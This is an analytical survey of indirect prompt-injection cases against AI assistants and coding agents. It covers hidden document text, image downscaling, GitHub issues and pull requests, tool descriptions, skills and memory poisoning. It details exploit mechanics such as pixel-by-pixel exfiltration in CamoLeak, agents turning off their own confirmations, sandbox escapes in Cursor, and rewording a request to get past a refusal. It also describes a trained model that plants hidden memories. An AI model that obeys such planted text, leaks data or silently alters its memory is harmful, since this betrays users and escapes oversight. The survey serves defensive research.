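Scanning software often adds a layer of invisible text to a scanned page, which is otherwise only a picture, to make it searchable. An attacker can put different words in that layer from those in the picture. Metadata is less dependable for attackers, because the assistant's software may never pass it to the model. Chang and colleagues' example, an instruction in the metadata of an email attachment, works only if the assistant can read that field.

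Skills are normally plain text files, where an attacker can't hide text by changing its colour or font size. For this reason, PromptArmor used a Word file in the Cowork attack and made it look like plain text that someone had edited in Word. Job applicants and others have used the same methods to hide text in real CVs, academic papers and court filings.

Extraction can also help defenders because it turns hidden text into ordinary text. A commenter on Hacker News points out that recruiters can run a CV through a standard extraction program. Comparing the output with the visible page would expose most of the techniques in the table.

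However, attackers often don't need to hide the text they plant. Chang and colleagues label the planted text as visible in the setup PDF, the Einstein document and the customer list. People ask an assistant to read a file largely so that they don't have to, and an attacker can often rely on them not reading it.

### Images

Only one of the 36 cases in the table enters through an image. It dates from October 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images. According to Brodt and colleagues, the text was hidden in the image and changed only the model's response.

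Later image attacks mostly arrive through another surface, such as a web page. Willison describes Brave's 2025 follow-up to its work on Comet, which covers screenshots containing instructions that an AI browser can read but a person can't see. White text on a white page wouldn't show up in a screenshot, so the attacker has to make the text a slightly different colour from the background. The exploit belongs under web pages in the count.

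The security company Trail of Bits published a different technique in August 2025, which exploits the way software shrinks pictures. Many systems reduce a large image before passing it to the model. In the simplest method, reduction by a factor of k keeps one pixel from each block of k × k:

small(i, j) = large(k·i, k·j)

If a system shrinks an image by keeping every fourth pixel in each row and column, the model receives one pixel in 16. An attacker can set those pixels to spell out an instruction and leave the rest as an ordinary photograph. The altered pixels are scattered and easy to overlook at full size, but they sit side by side in the reduced copy. Other methods average neighbouring pixels, so the attacker has to calculate values that still produce the text. In either case, the attacker must know or guess the method and the final size. The user approves the full-size image but the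 model sees only the reduced copy, so a preview of that copy would be a sensible safeguard.

Images could well become a more common entry point, since more products accept them. When PromptArmor retested Claude for Excel, it noted that users could now upload files and images directly to the chat, which gives attackers another way in. But the 2026 disclosures described above all used text in a document or spreadsheet.

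Images are rare in the record partly because people classify a picture in an email as email and a screenshot of a web page as a web page. Claude Computer Use works from screenshots, so the malicious pages in its two entries in the 36-case table presumably reached the model as images, but Brodt and colleagues list both as visited web pages. Chang and colleagues do not include the distinction between text, image and audio in their nine dimensions, but suggest it as a possible extension.

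Image injections are probably also less common because they take more effort than hidden text. Brodt and colleagues cite research in which image injections worked even when the attacker could see only the model's output, so attackers don't need access to its internals. But they do have to make sure the model reads the words correctly after any resizing, which isn't a problem with one-point white text in a Word file. Images make more sense where a filter already blocks the text, or where the agent reads only the screen.

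## How do injections enter through code repositories and issue trackers?

A code repository holds a project's source files and the discussion around them, and on a public project strangers write much of that discussion. A coding agent reads both and can usually run commands, so a sentence in a stranger's bug report can lead it to run code on a developer's machine.

### What a coding agent reads, and who can write it

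On most public GitHub projects, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) or a pull request, which proposes a change and includes the changed files. Maintainers decide whether to merge those files into the main version, but an agent may read them before then.

| Content | Who can write it | When an agent reads it | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue title, text or comment on a public project | Anyone with an account | The user asks about open issues, or an automated agent sorts new ones | GitHub MCP, IdentityMesh, Cline |
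| Pull request description | Anyone with an account | Someone asks for an explanation or a review | CamoLeak |
| Files in an unmerged pull request | Anyone with an account | An automated reviewer downloads the proposed version | GitInject |
| README, source file or code comment in the main version | Maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, or anyone who publishes a project of their own | The user asks the agent to set up or explain the project | README study, CVE-2025-53773 |
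| Ticket in a company's tracker | Employees, plus outsiders where support messages become tickets | The user asks for help with the ticket | AgentFlayer |

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a review of 78 studies, sorts attackers into three levels. Even attackers at the lowest level can post issues, pull requests and code comments. The review is more useful for understanding the kinds of attack than for counting them, since its abstract gives 42 attack techniques and its list of contributions gives 31.

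Agents also load a project's standing instructions from files such as CLAUDE.md (Claude Code), AGENTS.md (Codex) and GEMINI.md (Gemini CLI). These files resemble skills, but they come with the project's code, so the count includes them as repository content.

The command line matters because a command runs with whatever permissions the agent has and can start other programs whose contents the model never sees. The model only produces text. The program around it takes a command from that text, runs it, and adds the result to the model's context. For example, when a command installs a package with npm, the package manager for JavaScript, npm runs scripts that the package's author attached. *Clinejection* (Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, 2026) points out that the model has no chance to inspect such a script before it runs. The planted sentence therefore only needs to name a package to install,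 and doesn't have to contain anything that looks like malware.

### The GitHub MCP case: from a public issue to private repositories

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) describes an attack on developers who connect an agent to their GitHub account through GitHub's official MCP server. The security company showed the attack on a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories.

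1. The attacker opens an issue on the public game. It asks for more information about the project's author, including the author's other repositories.
2. The owner asks Claude 4 Opus, running in the Claude Desktop application, to look at the game's open issues.
3. Claude fetches the issues through the MCP server and reads the planted text.
4. Claude reads the private repositories, which it can do because the owner's access covers them.
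5. Claude writes what it found into a new pull request on the public game, where anyone can read it.

The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. No tool was malicious, and the attacker never directly accessed the private repositories.

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the attack works only if the user has turned that off or approves without reading. Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "Always Allow" but doesn't say how many, and it gives no success rate for the attack. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that confirmation protects users only if they check the details every time, which becomes a burden when an agent makes many calls.

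GitHub couldn't fix this by patching the server, because the server was carrying out requests from the user's agent. Invariant Labs recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session, which would have stopped step 4, and it sells software that enforces such rules. DevClass reports another proposal, to show the agent only issues and comments from people who already have permission to change the code. That would also hide most bug reports from ordinary users, which are often why people ask an agent to read the issues.

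The case isn't in the 36-case table, although it is one of the clearest examples of this surface. Maloyan and Namiot illustrate it with a hidden comment asking for login keys on the developer's own machine, whereas Invariant Labs demonstrated the theft of private repository contents. A coder would assign both accounts to the same surface but record different harms.

### CamoLeak: a hidden comment in a pull request

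GitHub lets authors put hidden comments in pull request descriptions. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* showed that Copilot Chat, the assistant on GitHub's website, read these comments. When someone opened the pull request and asked Copilot about it, Copilot received the attacker's instructions while working with that person's access to private repositories.

Getting the data out was harder than in EchoLeak, where a Microsoft service would fetch any address. GitHub's browser rules blocked images from outside domains. Its image proxy, Camo, fetched only addresses that GitHub had already signed, so Copilot couldn't make up an address containing stolen text. The researcher had GitHub sign one image address for each letter and symbol, put them all in the hidden comment, and told Copilot to spell out the secret in images, each a single transparent pixel. The order in which the requests reached the researcher's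 server gave the text.

In one test this revealed the description of an unpatched vulnerability from a private project. The researcher found the flaw in June 2025 and rated it 9.6 out of 10. GitHub fixed it by 14 August, turning off images in Copilot Chat. Like Microsoft's fix for the Bing Chat image leak, this stopped data from leaking through images but left the injection surface open.

OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 8 October and labels the case an AI incident, a category for events that led to harm. Legit Security reports only its own demonstration, so a search for real attacks based on that label would include a proof of concept.

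### CVE-2025-53773: an agent that switches off its own confirmations

Johann Rehberger found that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, could write files in the project folder without asking, including a settings file where one setting turned off every confirmation. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how planted text could make Copilot change that setting and then run any command on the developer's machine. Rehberger used this to connect the machine to a remote control server.

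Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Two other researchers or teams had found it too, and Microsoft, which was already tracking it, released a fix in August. According to Maloyan and Namiot, users must now take an explicit action to turn off confirmations. Rehberger also found other files that Copilot could rewrite to run code, and he warned that one agent could change the configuration of another in the same folder.

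Rehberger put his injection in a source file because that was easiest to test, and he listed issues, web pages and tool responses as other possible entry points. Brodt and colleagues list three entry points for the case, but only code matches the published demonstration, so it makes sense to keep the case under repositories.

The official vulnerability record doesn't identify the data surface, and neither does EchoLeak's. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio* (2025) reproduces the record, listing the flaw as a command injection with a severity of 7.8 that had not been exploited when Microsoft patched it.

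### Tickets and browser agents

Companies often copy customer messages into the tracker their developers use. Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs published an attack on 1 August 2025 that exploits this. A customer emails a support address, the help desk creates a Jira ticket, and a developer asks the coding agent Cursor to deal with it.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports that Cursor cited security when it refused the first ticket, which asked for API keys. When Simakov called the keys "apples" instead, Cursor found a login token in the repository and leaked it. A second test targeted cloud credentials in a file elsewhere on the machine. Cursor refused several versions before one worked, and it read the file even though Simakov had turned on a setting meant to protect files outside the project. The credentials were dummies, and Cursor prepared the leak but didn't complete it because she had turned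 off automatic running.

If the steps did not run automatically, the developer would see each one before it happened. Cursor's team called the problem a known issue and advised users to connect only to sources with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow for a tracker where both employees and customers write.

The case counts as a ticket because Simakov's tests began with one and Brodt and colleagues list one. An outsider using the route she describes would begin with an email, and the counting rule would then classify the case as email, raising that total from four cases to five.

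An issue can do damage even if the agent has no command line. In the IdentityMesh attack on the Comet browser, the issue contained what looked like four troubleshooting steps: open Gmail, read the latest email, paste it into a comment, and mark the issue as resolved. Lanyado, Dror and Oxenberg (2025) explain in *IdentityMesh* that Comet could do this because the user was logged in to both Gmail and the issue tracker, and Comet acted without asking by default. Marking the issue as resolved would also remove it from the list of open issues.

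Lanyado and colleagues describe two further scenarios, which begin with a contact form and a support portal instead of GitHub. Their company, Lasso Security, says it ran its demonstrations as controlled tests, so IdentityMesh is a proof of concept. Only the Comet version fits the repository label in the 36-case table.

### How often do agents obey a README?

The cases above show that an attack can work but rarely how often it does. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* reported a study that measured this for setup instructions. The researchers took 500 README files from open source projects in five programming languages and inserted one malicious step into each, such as uploading a configuration file to an outside server on the pretext of synchronising it. They then had agents running Claude, GPT and Gemini models set up the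 projects.

The agents leaked data in up to 85 per cent of cases. The programming language and the position of the malicious step made little difference, but the wording mattered. Direct commands succeeded about 84 per cent of the time, while agents sometimes skipped steps phrased as suggestions. When the step was two links away from the README, the rate was about 91 per cent. This is above the 85 per cent maximum, so the two figures presumably come from different tests.

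The researchers also gave 15 people three documents each and asked them to flag anything unusual. None found the malicious step. More than half of the reviews flagged nothing unusual, and 40 per cent dealt with grammar or wording. Rule-based detectors flagged many harmless files because a README normally contains commands and file paths. AI classifiers raised fewer false alarms but missed attacks, especially in linked files.

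These rates are high partly because the user asked the agent to follow the document, as with HiddenLayer's setup PDF. Chang and colleagues point out that a line asking for a report to be sent somewhere is content when an agent is summarising the file, but a legitimate command when the agent has been told to carry out the file's instructions. The README study recommends checking requested actions more carefully the more sensitive they are, a defence that doesn't require the agent to recognise an attack.

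The study doesn't measure how an attacker would get the step into a README that people use. Anyone can publish a new project, but changing an established one requires a maintainer to accept the edit. The human reviewers' results suggest that a maintainer might accept it.

### GitInject: issue text against configuration files

Many projects now run an agent automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request. The agent runs in the project's build pipeline, a set of jobs on GitHub's computers that test and publish the software, and it holds a token that lets it act on the repository. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found about 30,300 workflow files on GitHub that refer to Anthropic's version of this agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's.

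Isbarov and colleagues tested these agents by running real workflows in temporary repositories and checking what changed on GitHub. Of 69 live attack attempts, 14 succeeded. Among three earlier test suites that simulate the tools, AgentDojo missed ten of the 14, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all of them. One reason is that GitHub's standard download step leaves the repository token in a file that a simulated machine doesn't contain.

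The study covers eleven attacks, each run five times, and distinguishes two entry points. An attacker can write instructions in the text of a pull request or issue, which the agent receives as part of the user's message. The attacker can also add a configuration file to the pull request. The pipeline downloads the proposed version, and before the agent begins reviewing, it loads the file as instructions from the project's owner.

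| Model | Attacks through issue or pull request text | Attacks through a configuration file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

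Isbarov and colleagues don't give totals, but their rows add up to 4 successes in 30 combinations of model and attack for issue or pull request text, and 14 in 18 for configuration files. These totals are not directly comparable because the two columns contain partly different attacks. It is fairer to compare cases where the same instructions were delivered both ways. There were 14 such pairs among the seven models against which a configuration file attack succeeded, and in ten of them the file worked and the pull request text failed.

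One attack contained no commands. A pull request added a security module that compared secret tokens in a way that lets an attacker guess them from response times. A configuration file included a statement that a separate team checks comparisons of this kind. Claude, acting as the reviewer, didn't report the flaw when the file was present, but did when Isbarov and colleagues left it out.

Each attack was run only five times, though repeated runs on GitHub always agreed. When none of n runs succeeds, the upper end of a 95 per cent Wilson interval is z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96. For n = 5 that is 43 per cent, so zero successes in five runs is weak evidence that an attack never works. Isbarov and colleagues also changed the trigger of the Gemini workflow so that pull requests from outsiders could reach its stored secrets. The results for that workflow therefore describe a setup that projects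 may choose, not the published default.

Two of the Claude Code attacks carried over to GitLab and Hugging Face, where attacks through configuration files succeeded in all five runs each time. Attacks through pull request text failed every time on GitHub and GitLab, but on Hugging Face they stole a token in all five runs. Isbarov and colleagues suspect that the Hugging Face agent doesn't separate the user's message from the owner's instructions, though they didn't verify this.

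Each defence was measured against nine attacks that arrive by pull request, and against five harmless reviews that the agent should still complete:

| Defence | Harmless reviews completed (of 5) | Attacks that still succeed (of 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the token in the downloaded files | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files, including configuration files | 4 | 3 |
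| Review only trusted authors' contributions | 4 | 0 |
| The first three defences together | 4 | 2 |
| All four defences together | 3 | 0 |

Reviewing only contributions from trusted authors resembles the filter that DevClass reported for the GitHub MCP server. It stops every attack in this test because strangers sent them all, but it also means that strangers get no review. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run has a similar drawback, and Isbarov and colleagues left that option out because they were studying fully automatic review.

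Researchers have also attacked agents through configuration files that developers install themselves. Isbarov and colleagues cite AIShellJack, which planted 314 attack texts in rules files for Cursor and Copilot and succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time. There, the developer copies a poisoned file from a public collection, while in GitInject the attacker submits the file with the change under review.

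### Cline, February 2026: an outsider uses the flaw

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open source coding agent, set up Claude to sort new issues in its GitHub repository and allowed it to run commands for any GitHub user who opened one. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) calls this equivalent to giving every GitHub user command-line access.

The sorting agent had few permissions on the repository itself, so the attack took a detour through GitHub's cache, a store of downloaded files that different jobs in a project share:

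1. An issue title tells Claude to install a package, and the package's script runs the attacker's code.
2. That code fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the genuine entries.
3. The code adds poisoned entries under the names that Cline's nightly release job looks for.
4. The nightly job loads them, and the attacker's code can then read the credentials for publishing Cline.

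Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026, got no useful answer to several messages, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February someone used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours.

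*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Downloads can include repeat installations and automated systems, so fewer machines may have been affected than the title suggests. Rizwan stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the attacker changed nothing else, but users still received an agent they hadn't asked for, with full access to their systems.

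The evidence that a prompt injection started this is good but partly circumstantial. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An account with a name imitating GitHub's automation had opened the issue on 28 January, with an injection in the title that pointed to the attacker's package. Khan separately found signs of cache poisoning in failed release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have carried out each step but doesn't show logs of an attacker doing so.

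The issue came 12 days before Khan's article, but Khan had already tested his attack on a public copy of Cline's repository. Bargury concludes that the outsider found the attack there and copied the technique. According to the AI Incident Database, Khan said he did not conduct overt tests on Cline's own repository.

Bargury thinks the outsider was probably a bug hunter, because the same account had just attacked a New Relic repository that invited such attempts and because the published package did so little. The case still counts as "in the wild" because Cline hadn't agreed to a test, the planted text reached a live agent, and people outside the project installed the result, though it fits awkwardly with a definition that excludes researchers. The GitHub MCP, CamoLeak, Copilot, AgentFlayer and IdentityMesh cases remain proofs of concept. So does Guan's April 2026 work, cited by Isbarov and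 colleagues, in which titles, issue text and hidden comments led agents from three companies to reveal credentials.

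## How do tool descriptions, skills and memory carry injections?

In the GitInject tests, malicious instructions in a configuration file usually succeeded where the same instructions in a pull request failed, because the agent loaded the file as its owner's instructions. Tool descriptions, skills and saved memories reach a model in much the same way. An agent needs them to know how its tools work, how to do particular kinds of task and what its user prefers, so the software around the model supplies them as guidance to follow.

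Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *SKILL-INJECT* that the usual defences, such as marking outside text or scanning it for commands, try to separate instructions from data. A skill consists entirely of instructions, so a defence would have to work out which of them are malicious. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan in advance from the user's request, but people install skills to add steps that the request doesn't mention.

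| Content | Who writes it | When the model receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool description | Whoever runs the tool server | When the agent connects to the server, before any call |
| Tool output | Whoever wrote the data that the tool fetches | After a call |
| Skill description | The skill's author | At the start of a session |
| Skill body | The skill's author | When the agent decides that the skill fits the task |
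| Memory | The agent, from what it was told or has read | At the start of a session, or when a search retrieves it |

### Tool descriptions

When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends a list of the tools it offers, with each tool's name, parameters and a description in ordinary language. The agent's software passes this list to the model so that it can choose which tools to call. Because the model reads the descriptions before it calls anything, text planted in a description can take effect even if the user never asks for what that tool does.

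Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) called the practice of putting malicious instructions in a tool's description "tool poisoning", and the security company listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among those susceptible. Willison explains it with a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third parameter, a "sidenote". The description tells the model to read a private file and put the contents in the sidenote. The tool sends the sidenote to the attacker and then returns the correct sum.

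Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (23 April 2025) describes a tool description that tells the model to forward the whole conversation so far to the attacker once the user types a phrase such as "thank you". The trigger can also be a pattern in the conversation, such as an API key or an internal project name, so that the attacker collects only valuable conversations. Nassi and colleagues used the same trick with "thanks" in their calendar invitations, but the assistant had to retrieve the invitation before the instruction entered the context, whereas a tool description is there from the start.

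A malicious server can also exploit an agent's access to a trusted one. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) demonstrated an untrusted server stealing message history from an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent had legitimate access to the messages.

The 36-case table contains one such case, MCP History Theft. The name best fits the Trail of Bits demonstration, though the WhatsApp demonstration also involves stolen history. The classification is the same for both.

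The attacker has to persuade somebody to install the server, which is harder than sending an email. Once the server is installed, its description appears in every session without a search having to retrieve it.

### Tool output: CurXecute and DuneSlide

Tool output is the data that comes back from a call, and an honest tool can return a stranger's text. CurXecute, an exploit against the coding agent Cursor, worked this way. The Hacker News (2025) gives the sequence:

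1. The user connects Cursor to Slack through an MCP server.
2. The attacker posts a message containing instructions in a public Slack channel.
3. The user asks Cursor to summarise their Slack messages, and the server returns the attacker's message with the rest.
4. Cursor follows the instructions and adds an entry to the file that lists its MCP servers.
5. Cursor starts any new entry in that file without asking, so the attacker's command runs on the user's machine.

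Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, reports that the Cursor flaw had a severity of 8.6 and was fixed in version 1.3. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025) gives the fixed version as 1.3.9 and describes the flaw more narrowly. In its account, Cursor asked for approval before editing an existing settings file of this kind but not before creating one, so the attack worked only in projects without that file.

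The attacker's text came in through a Slack message, so the case counts as a chat message. The attack did its damage in a file, and the official record's title refers to "MCP Special Files", which could easily lead a coder to classify the case as a poisoned tool. The Slack server worked properly throughout.

DuneSlide, from 2026, is a pair of flaws that let planted text break out of Cursor's sandbox, the restricted environment where Cursor runs commands without asking. Ravia (2026) writes in *DuneSlide* that the text could arrive through an MCP server's response or a web search result after an ordinary user request.

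Both flaws let the agent overwrite the program that enforces the sandbox, after which later commands run without restriction. In the first, CVE-2026-50548, Cursor let the model choose the folder a command runs in and allowed the command to write there, so an injection only had to make the model name a folder outside the project (MITRE, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory*, 2026).

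The second flaw, CVE-2026-50549, involves a symbolic link, a file that points to another file. Before writing, Cursor followed the link to check that its destination was inside the project. If it couldn't follow the link, it checked the link's own location, which was inside the project, and went ahead with the write. An attacker could stop Cursor from following the link by removing permission to read the path, according to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026).

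Ravia rates the severity of both flaws 9.8, while the records list 9.3 on version 4 of the scale. Cursor fixed them in version 3.0, released on 2 April. An assessment added to each record in June lists no known exploitation.

Cursor had at first rejected the reports, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. According to Ravia, it took this position even for a standard integration such as the official one for Linear, an issue tracker. But a trustworthy server can still return untrusted text, such as a Linear ticket that a stranger wrote.

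DuneSlide is harder to classify than CurXecute. Ravia's description lists "MCP server" first, but that is a route, and the first place listed where an attacker could write is a web page. DuneSlide therefore counts as a web page here, although someone who takes Linear as the typical example could reasonably choose "ticket". The official records don't settle the question, because they contain no reference to prompt injection or its source, only to harm from "a malicious agent". DuneSlide is too late for the 36-case table, so its classification doesn't affect the table.

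### Skills

A skill is a folder containing a main file of instructions and sometimes scripts. At the start of a session, the agent receives only each skill's name, location and short description, and it reads the rest when it judges the skill relevant. Most users install skills that somebody else wrote, and Schmotz and colleagues doubt that many people read them closely first.

Even a close reading of a skill may not reveal an injection. In the invisible-Unicode case that Chang and colleagues labelled as coming from a trusted source, the altered file was a security best-practices skill from OpenAI's curated collection. When the user invoked the skill, Claude read the added characters and ran a shell command that the attacker had specified. The hidden text is clear once revealed, so a program that checks for such characters would catch an attack that a careful reader would miss.

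Schmotz and colleagues measured what happens when the text is in plain sight. They planted instructions in 23 skills and gave agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ordinary tasks that used them, for a total of 202 pairs of injection and task. They distinguish two kinds of injection:

- **Obvious** ones are harmful in any setting, such as deleting the file system or encrypting the user's files for ransom.
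- **Contextual** ones could be legitimate. One skill for making presentations, for instance, includes a step to back up each document to a central server. That is sensible if the company owns the server and theft if it doesn't.

With no further guidance, agents carried out between 41 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) of the contextual injections. Schmotz and colleagues note that these figures are hard to interpret as failures, because an agent that backs up a file as its installed skill directs may be doing its job. So they also tested the agents with a company policy that forbade the action. The policy lowered the rates for most models but didn't bring them near zero.

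The obvious injections are a cleaner test. Their success rates in a single run ranged from 8.5 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3 per cent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Larger models were not reliably safer, since Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 complied 46.3 per cent of the time, more often than the smaller Haiku. These models date from 2025, and the GitInject results suggest that newer ones may do better.

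An attacker gained from each additional part of the skill that they could change. Moving the harmful step from the instructions into a script raised success from 53.8 to 71.8 per cent for contextual injections, and from 53.7 to 62.8 per cent for obvious ones, often because the model ran the script without looking inside. (The text of the paper claims an average gain of over 30 points, which its own table doesn't support.)

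Adding one sentence to the skill's short description also helped. These are the average rates for contextual injections in three models:

| Company policy | Planted text in the body only | Body and description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Forbids the action | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Approves the action | 43.1% | 50.1% |

When the description included the extra sentence, agents told that the action was forbidden complied about as often as agents with no policy and an unaltered description. Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the altered description makes the harmful step look like part of the skill's purpose. The description also sits in the system prompt alongside the policy, so it carries more weight against the policy than an email would.

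Language models that screened skills for safety passed 88 to 99 per cent of the clean ones and caught most of the injected ones. But most of the models still rejected a skill when a policy expressly approved the odd-looking step, so they were reacting to how an instruction looked rather than whether it was authorised.

### What malicious skills contain

Schmotz and colleagues wrote their own injections. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes 703 malicious skills that other people had uploaded to public registries and sharing platforms. With 27 samples from existing tools and 3,214 that the researchers generated, the total is 3,944. The dataset also contains 4,000 harmless skills for comparison.

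Each generated skill was run with a real coding agent in a sandbox and kept only if the harmful behaviour occurred. Skills with malicious code passed this test 94.5 per cent of the time, against 75.8 per cent for skills with malicious instructions. Instructions work only if the model follows them, whereas code does the same thing every time it runs.

Guo and colleagues report that prompt injection was "nearly absent" among the 703 skills they collected, but that finding depends on how they label the attacks. In 86.3 per cent of the skills, the file lists a prerequisite with a trustworthy-looking name, often a variant of "openclaw-agent", and the agent installs malware in its place. Their own example of prompt injection is such a skill, one for Google Workspace with instructions for the agent to download and run openclaw-agent. Their count evidently puts this pattern in another category.

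Under the definition used here, text in a skill is prompt injection if it makes an agent install malware nobody asked for. Most of the 703 malicious skills would qualify, at least where the agent rather than the user carries out the step. Depending on the definition, the same collection can therefore support the claim that real malicious skills hardly ever use prompt injection or that they nearly always do.

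The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. Two accounts uploaded 81 per cent of it, and a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency dominates. Counting each campaign once makes more sense than counting every file, since a campaign's files are copies of one attack under different names. This leaves skills with only a few cases, whereas counting files would make them outnumber all 32 indirect cases in the 36-case table many times over.

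The lopsided sample also affects security tools. Guo and colleagues tested 12 detectors, and the best one designed for skills found 98.4 per cent of the code attacks but did far worse on malicious instructions. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on the full benchmark but at the top on the collected skills alone, and the share of attacks it found differed by 66 percentage points between the two. Tools borrowed from software scanning and prompt injection defence also did poorly, and in the worst case flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills. A result like this was to be expected, because a prompt injection detector that looks for instructions will find them in every skill.

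### Memory: where the text came from

A note planted in an assistant's memory can keep working long after the attacker's page or email is gone. In the published cases, the assistant wrote the note itself because of something it had read elsewhere.

| Case | Where the text entered | What the saved note did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT SpAIware, September 2024 | Web page | Leaked the user's later conversations |
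| ChatGPT remote-control extension, October 2024 | Web page | Put later sessions under the attacker's control |
| Windsurf SpAIware, August 2025 | Repository content | Leaked data in later sessions |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, reported to Microsoft in 2025 | Uploaded document | Leaked passwords and codes that the user typed |

The entry points for the first three come from the 36-case table. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports that Rehberger planted the SpAIware instructions by hand through web content. OpenAI then closed the route used to send data out, but untrusted content could still make ChatGPT save a memory. That may be why a remote-control version was possible a month later. The variant in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, entered through a project's files.

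*Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger's account of the Copilot case on Embrace The Red, explains why the document about Einstein described earlier made Copilot wait for the user's reply before saving anything. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation and finds that it mostly helps get past a model's safeguards.

According to the saved note, the user wanted Copilot to immediately display any password or code in an HTML preview, using a font from the attacker's server. Loading the font made the browser request an address that contained the password. Copilot already removed image tags from these previews, but it restricted fonts less strictly.

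The only sign visible to the user was a small line under their message reading "Memory updated". Memory was on by default for companies, and in April 2026 Microsoft's documentation still said that the audit log did not record changes to it. An administrator who suspected a leak would have had no record of when the note appeared or which document had caused it.

According to Rehberger, Microsoft fixed the memory writes on 6 December 2025 and the font leak on 5 March 2026. In the three months between, a poisoned document could still leak data in the session where the user opened it, but it could no longer use memory to continue the attack in later sessions.

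Microsoft (2026) has since published a similar example in which a shared document contains hidden instructions that do nothing until a later, unrelated conversation, when they cause the assistant to update its memory. This attack also starts in a document. Microsoft now checks memories with its injection classifiers as the assistant writes them. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies plant text in assistants' memory through buttons on web pages. Those injections start on the web page, because the button supplies the text.

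### Does the claim survive a purpose-built memory attack?

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, published in July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to plant false memories in personal agents such as OpenClaw. OpenClaw keeps its notes in plain text files and loads the main ones in every session.

The attacker can't touch those files, query the agent or see how it responds, and can only send one email. For the attack to succeed, the agent has to save the false note, not mention it in its reply, and later act on it in a new session. In one test case, the false note was that the user's daily limit for sending money through Zelle, a payment service, had gone up to $10,000.

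Simple instructions to save something quietly almost always failed against the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model, MemGhost, to write the emails. They trained it against a copy of a personal agent that they ran themselves, rewarding it when the agent saved the note and its reply gave nothing away. In 56 new test cases, the complete attack worked 49 times (87.5 per cent) against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and 40 times (71.4 per cent) against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6.

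The Hacker News notes that these figures come from scheduled background runs, where the agent often sends the user no message. Success was generally lower when the user was present to see the reply. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox. Yechao Zhang, the first author, later told the outlet that the team had sent the emails through ordinary Gmail accounts and that more than half of the cases still ended with the note saved. Gmail filtered out some versions. That follow-up isn't in the paper yet, and nobody has reported the attack being used against real people.

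OpenClaw objected that its guidance tells users to have a separate agent, without access to memory or files, read untrusted email and pass on a summary. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that arrangement. It would probably help, although a summary can still repeat a false fact from the email. OpenClaw's policy treats prompt injection alone as out of scope for a security fix, so an attack like this may never get a CVE identifier.

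Although the study is about memory, it supports the claim that memory is storage, because the text entered by email. Classifying the attack under memory on the basis of the title would hide the entry point that a defender needs to watch. The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings in August. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* lists the sources of poisoned memories that Forcepoint identified, including web pages, shared documents, support tickets, email footers, and Slack or Teams messages. Nearly all of these already have their own row in the count.

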